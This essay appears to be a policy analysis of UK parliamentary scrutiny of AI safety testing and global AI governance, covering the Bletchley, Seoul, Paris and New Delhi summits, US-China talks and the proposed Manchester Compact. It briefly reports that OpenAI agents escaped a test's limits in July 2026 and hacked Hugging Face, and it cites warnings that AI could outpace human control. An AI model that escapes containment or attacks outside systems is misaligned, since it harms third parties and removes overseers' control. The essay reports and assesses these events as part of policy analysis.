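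Like the declaration, the testing agreement was not legally binding. Clifford said the companies had joined in good faith but could "in theory" walk away "tomorrow". In the Commons, Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked Donelan how the government would compel a new company to take part, or stop an existing one from leaving. She called the agreement "monumental" but answered neither question.

Clark also said in PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* that if testers discovered something dangerous, the government would have to act, "but the mechanism for acting has not been determined". For example, if the institute found a week before a model's release that the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, it could warn the company and ministers, but the agreement gave nobody the power to delay the release. Several delegates at Bletchley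 suggested that governments would eventually have to put voluntary promises into law, and perhaps require developers to prove some models safe before releasing them.

The last result was a commitment to two more summits, in South Korea and France. Clifford thought this mattered because it gave governments fixed dates to check whether participants had kept the promises they made at Bletchley.

### Did the companies open their models?

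Clark began checking before the first of those dates. On 17 April 2024 he asked Donelan whether the institute had received access to the new models developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made the changes it requested. She said the institute was testing models before and after release, but that she could not name them because the information was commercially sensitive. She added that where testers found risks, "we expect relevant action to be taken", according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024).

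Two days later the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. In May the institute published results for five models, all already publicly available.

In its final report, the committee said that the reported lack of access would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission and public trust. It asked the government to identify the models the institute had tested before release, and to say what the testers found and whether any developer had declined to make changes. If a developer had refused access altogether, the committee wanted ministers to name it and publish its reasons.

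The demand to name companies was sensible, and about the strongest available without a new law. The committee said that a refusal would contravene the Bletchley agreement, but the agreement provided no penalty. Commercial secrecy was a poor reason for Donelan not to name the models, because she could have told Parliament whether a company had kept its public promise without revealing its technical details.

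Access did improve. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests they had run on new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. But ministers have not delivered the statutory footing they promised in January 2025, so the institute still sees unreleased models only when their developers agree. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the government was relying on the institute, a growing industry of private AI checkers, and "robust regulation at the point of use". The last of these does little to help testers who need access to a model before its release.

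That July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The harm happened during testing, so an inspection just before public release might have come too late. Some delegates at Bletchley had suggested that governments start testing earlier, while developers were still training their models.

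Chi Onwurah, who now chairs Clark's old committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the incident. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident he was in developers' pre-release tests and whether their voluntary commitments "remain sufficient". She also objected that Clifford had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic, one of the nine companies in the testing agreement, while still chairing a public research funding agency.

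## Why is a common framework for AI so hard to agree?

Governments and companies made only voluntary promises at Bletchley, and six months later the committee doubted that the world could or should go much further. Its final report, which UK Parliament published on 28 May 2024, gave the eleventh challenge a new heading, stating that a global governance regime for AI "may not be realistic nor desirable", even if cooperation could bring economic and security benefits.

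The members noted that Britain was already discussing AI in the Council of Europe, the G7, the G20, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the United Nations. They welcomed the Bletchley summit and hoped its momentum would last. But they rejected "harmonisation for harmonisation's sake". They thought some difference between countries' rules was inevitable and might simply be "healthy economic competition". They wanted future summits to set up channels for discussing safety risks and to share good practice, but not to start moving towards a global regime.

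### Did the committee change its mind?

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee probably did not want a world regulator. It had never asked for one, and in 2024 it was "unconvinced" by a global regime, the same word it had used in 2023 about a worldwide pause. The phrase "an international undertaking" was not a call for a treaty.

The committee changed its mind about harmonisation. In 2023 it presented countries' differing approaches as the problem and a "coordinated response" as the answer, and it quoted Maike Osborne in favour of "harmonised principles". By 2024 it thought the differences might be healthy. It also dropped Osborne's suggestion that the control of nuclear weapons could be a template for AI, and it now wanted Britain's national security bodies to lead on existential risk.

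The committee called a global regime both "unrealistic" and "undesirable", but nearly all its evidence was about whether one was realistic. It offered little to show that one was undesirable beyond the remark about healthy competition. Competition between regulators works well when each country lives with the results of its own rules. The committee's case against a global regime is therefore fairly good for hiring tools but poor for the most dangerous models, which can harm people in other countries.

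### Rivalry

The committee's main example of rivalry was G42, a leading AI developer in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The newspaper described the investment as part of US efforts to achieve supremacy over China in AI.

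Competition between countries for the lead in AI makes common rules harder to agree. Countries that are behind will object to a limit that slows everyone equally, because it preserves the leader's advantage, and the leader will not want a limit that lets the others catch up.

Still, G42's case doesn't quite support the committee's conclusion. The committee recorded that the company signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed them too, so companies on both sides of the contest over chips were willing to make the same safety promises. Rivalry is probably a bigger obstacle to binding rules than to voluntary commitments, because a country that follows the rules could lose ground to one that cheats.

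### What the Bletchley delegates could not settle

Even governments that trusted each other completely would disagree on many points. At the hearing after the Bletchley summit, Greg Clark asked Matt Clifford where agreement had been hardest to reach, and Clifford named three unresolved questions, according to the committee's transcript.

One point of disagreement was open-source AI, where a developer makes the full model available to anyone. Its supporters say that people should know how powerful systems work and be free to adapt them, without depending on "a small number of American companies". Its opponents call it "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies. Compromise is difficult because if nineteen countries forbid the release of a dangerous model and a twentieth allows it, people everywhere can download it from there.

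Delegates also disagreed about how broadly to define "safety". Clifford thought it "completely legitimate" to look beyond catastrophes, but said views varied widely on whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. A wider definition gives more governments a reason to attend a summit but makes agreement harder, since countries differ more over fairness at work than over keeping biological weapons from terrorists.

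The last question, which Clifford raised, was where the divide between "AI takers and AI makers" left the global south. In 2023 the few companies that could afford to train the largest models were all in the United States, London or China. A country that only uses AI may suspect that limits on new models are meant to protect the companies that already have them. Open models are also its cheapest route to an AI industry of its own, so it could see a safety rule against them as a trade barrier.

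Nuclear diplomacy met a similar objection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons while the other parties gave up the right to acquire any. In return, they were promised help with civil nuclear power and talks on disarmament. A comparable deal on AI would presumably have to offer access to models and computing power to the states that accepted its restrictions.

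### The button on Mars

Michael Cohen told the committee that the game theory of his deadly "geopolitical dominance" button "isn't that complicated". The table below illustrates his argument. North and South, the countries from the earlier hiring example, each decide whether to press the button, and the invented numbers show how good or bad each result is for South.

| What happens | If the button kills everyone | If it really brings dominance |
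|---|---|---|
| Neither presses | 0 | 0 |
| Only South presses | −100 | +10 |
| Only North presses | −100 | −10 |
| Both press | −100 | 0 |

If South is sure that the button is deadly, it can never gain by pressing it. The same is true of North, so if both are sure, both can safely leave the button alone and hardly need a treaty.

Suppose South is sure that the button brings dominance. Pressing is then better for South whatever North does, because South gets 10 instead of 0 if North holds back, and 0 instead of −10 if North presses. If the button is actually deadly, North's people die even if North knows this and holds back.

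Real governments are probably somewhere in between. With these numbers, if South trusts North to hold back, it will press if it thinks the chance of disaster is below about 9%. If South thinks North is 90% likely to press, it will press unless it thinks the chance of disaster is above 50%, because holding back would probably save nobody. A loss bigger than 100 would lower both thresholds, but distrust would still make pressing more tempting. Cohen's argument therefore works only if each country believes that the button is deadly and that the other country believes this too.

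In 2024 the expert paper for the Seoul summit said that there was no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes from AI were, or when they might happen. The British government called existential risks "high impact but low probability", and the committee thought this appeared to be accurate.

Another difficulty is that companies improve their AI models in many steps, most of which are useful and profitable, and nobody can say in advance which one will be disastrous. A government that accepts the danger in general can still think the next step is safe.

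### Checking that others have stopped

Even governments that fear the same risk will want proof that the others have held back. The committee acknowledged in 2023 that an inspection system like those for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. It was wrong to include biological weapons, since the 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectorate, partly because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

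AI has the same problem, since a data centre can train a medical model one month and a hacking model the next. Inspectors could count its specialised chips without learning what the chips were doing. A developer can also copy a finished model to another country, which nobody can do with a uranium enrichment plant.

Inspectors would learn more by looking inside the models, but governments and companies would have to give them access. Clifford told the committee that Britain's access agreements with three leading companies were "hugely complex" because of commercial and security secrets, even though those companies were willing. He thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, but he hoped its standards and the West's might move closer over time.

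### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the importance of interoperability. Separately, 27 countries agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI, the most specific promise of the series. Such a threshold might be the point at which a model could give a terrorist real help with a chemical or biological weapon. China had backed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the agreement on thresholds.

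The committee's report went to print the day after the Seoul summit closed, so members could record the promise of a shared threshold but had no time to see whether it would be kept. A shared threshold is a common rule on one narrow danger, which goes further than dialogue but falls far short of a global regime. The committee did not discuss whether it wanted more agreements of this kind.

France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025. Clifford had told the committee that both future hosts had accepted the event as "the AI safety summit", but France called its event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda. The official statement covered access to AI in poorer countries, jobs and energy use, as well as safety, but contained no shared thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not.

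Britain and the United States had different complaints. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address the harder questions of national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A redraft that satisfied one government could easily have been less acceptable to the other.

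The United States and Britain again backed a joint declaration at India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including China. The declaration dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI, which addressed the AI takers' complaint, and its initiatives were voluntary. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

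Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while specific commitments on dangerous models disappeared from the main text. This record seems to justify the committee's scepticism about a global regime. But the committee had asked the summits to concentrate instead on ways to discuss safety risks, and they did not do especially well at that.

### Washington, Beijing and the Manchester Compact

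American opposition hardened in 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" and to form partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September a White House official said Washington would press the other G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. China was more open to international oversight and did not oppose it within a United Nations framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

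The two rivals nevertheless began to talk. After a three-day summit in Washington that September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

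Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

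This is close to the dialogue that the committee recommended, though it took place privately between two rivals rather than at a summit of many countries. It also suggests that the committee gave too much weight to rivalry. The United States and China could restrict each other's technology and discuss its dangers in the same week. But they have not, at least in public, agreed to any commitment that each could check the other was keeping.

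Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact has four elements, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
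- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Quick reporting of incidents seems the easiest of these to agree, because the United States and China have already accepted a channel for it between them. Independent checks will be the hardest, because all inspection is hard. The announcement leaves open whether the compact would be binding and proposes no new world body, which may make it easier for the Americans to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

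The G20 includes the United States, China and several large countries that mostly use AI developed by others, which gives it a clear advantage over the like-minded group that agreed on testing at Bletchley. But its leaders normally agree their texts by consensus, so any of them can hold out for weaker wording. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through its G20 presidency but needs the support of both the United States and China.

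### If the danger grows

The difficulty of agreeing on a global AI regime is a reason to expect that there will not be one, but it does not make one unnecessary. The argument against the committee is that more powerful AI may make binding common rules more necessary without making them easier to agree.

Much of that case came from an AI Security Institute letter that Burnham cited to MPs on 30 November 2026. The letter said that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute believed, though it called this "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to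 The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, even a perfect British law would not protect Britain from a model that gets out of control in California or China.

The committee's own report supports this. In paragraph 211, the committee wrote that if existential risk came to seem more acute, governments should discuss it in "international fora, such as AI Safety Summits". Just before that, it recommended that the national security bodies assess the risk with the institute's support. The institute's letter is surely the sort of warning the committee had in mind. By the time of the letter, though, the summits had dropped "safety" from their name, and Burnham was turning to the G20 instead.

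In paragraph 211, the committee asked only for discussion. Discussion could help governments reach the shared belief that Cohen's argument requires, but it would not assure each of them that the others were holding back. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had called for a firmer measure, a treaty compelling developers to build an off-switch into their software. The committee reported his proposal but did not assess it.

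Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. A disaster might well persuade every government at once that the danger is real, but relying on one means that the harm occurs before governments agree. It is also unclear how severe the crisis would have to be. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September the White House was still opposing new oversight bodies.

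The committee also overlooked a smaller kind of agreement. If only a few countries can build the most dangerous models, those countries could accept binding limits on one or two dangers, with some way to check compliance, and every country could keep its own rules on hiring tools. This would not require a global regime or harmonisation for its own sake, but it would need the United States and China above all. Agreement would get harder as more countries learned to build such models, which is a good reason not to wait for a crisis.
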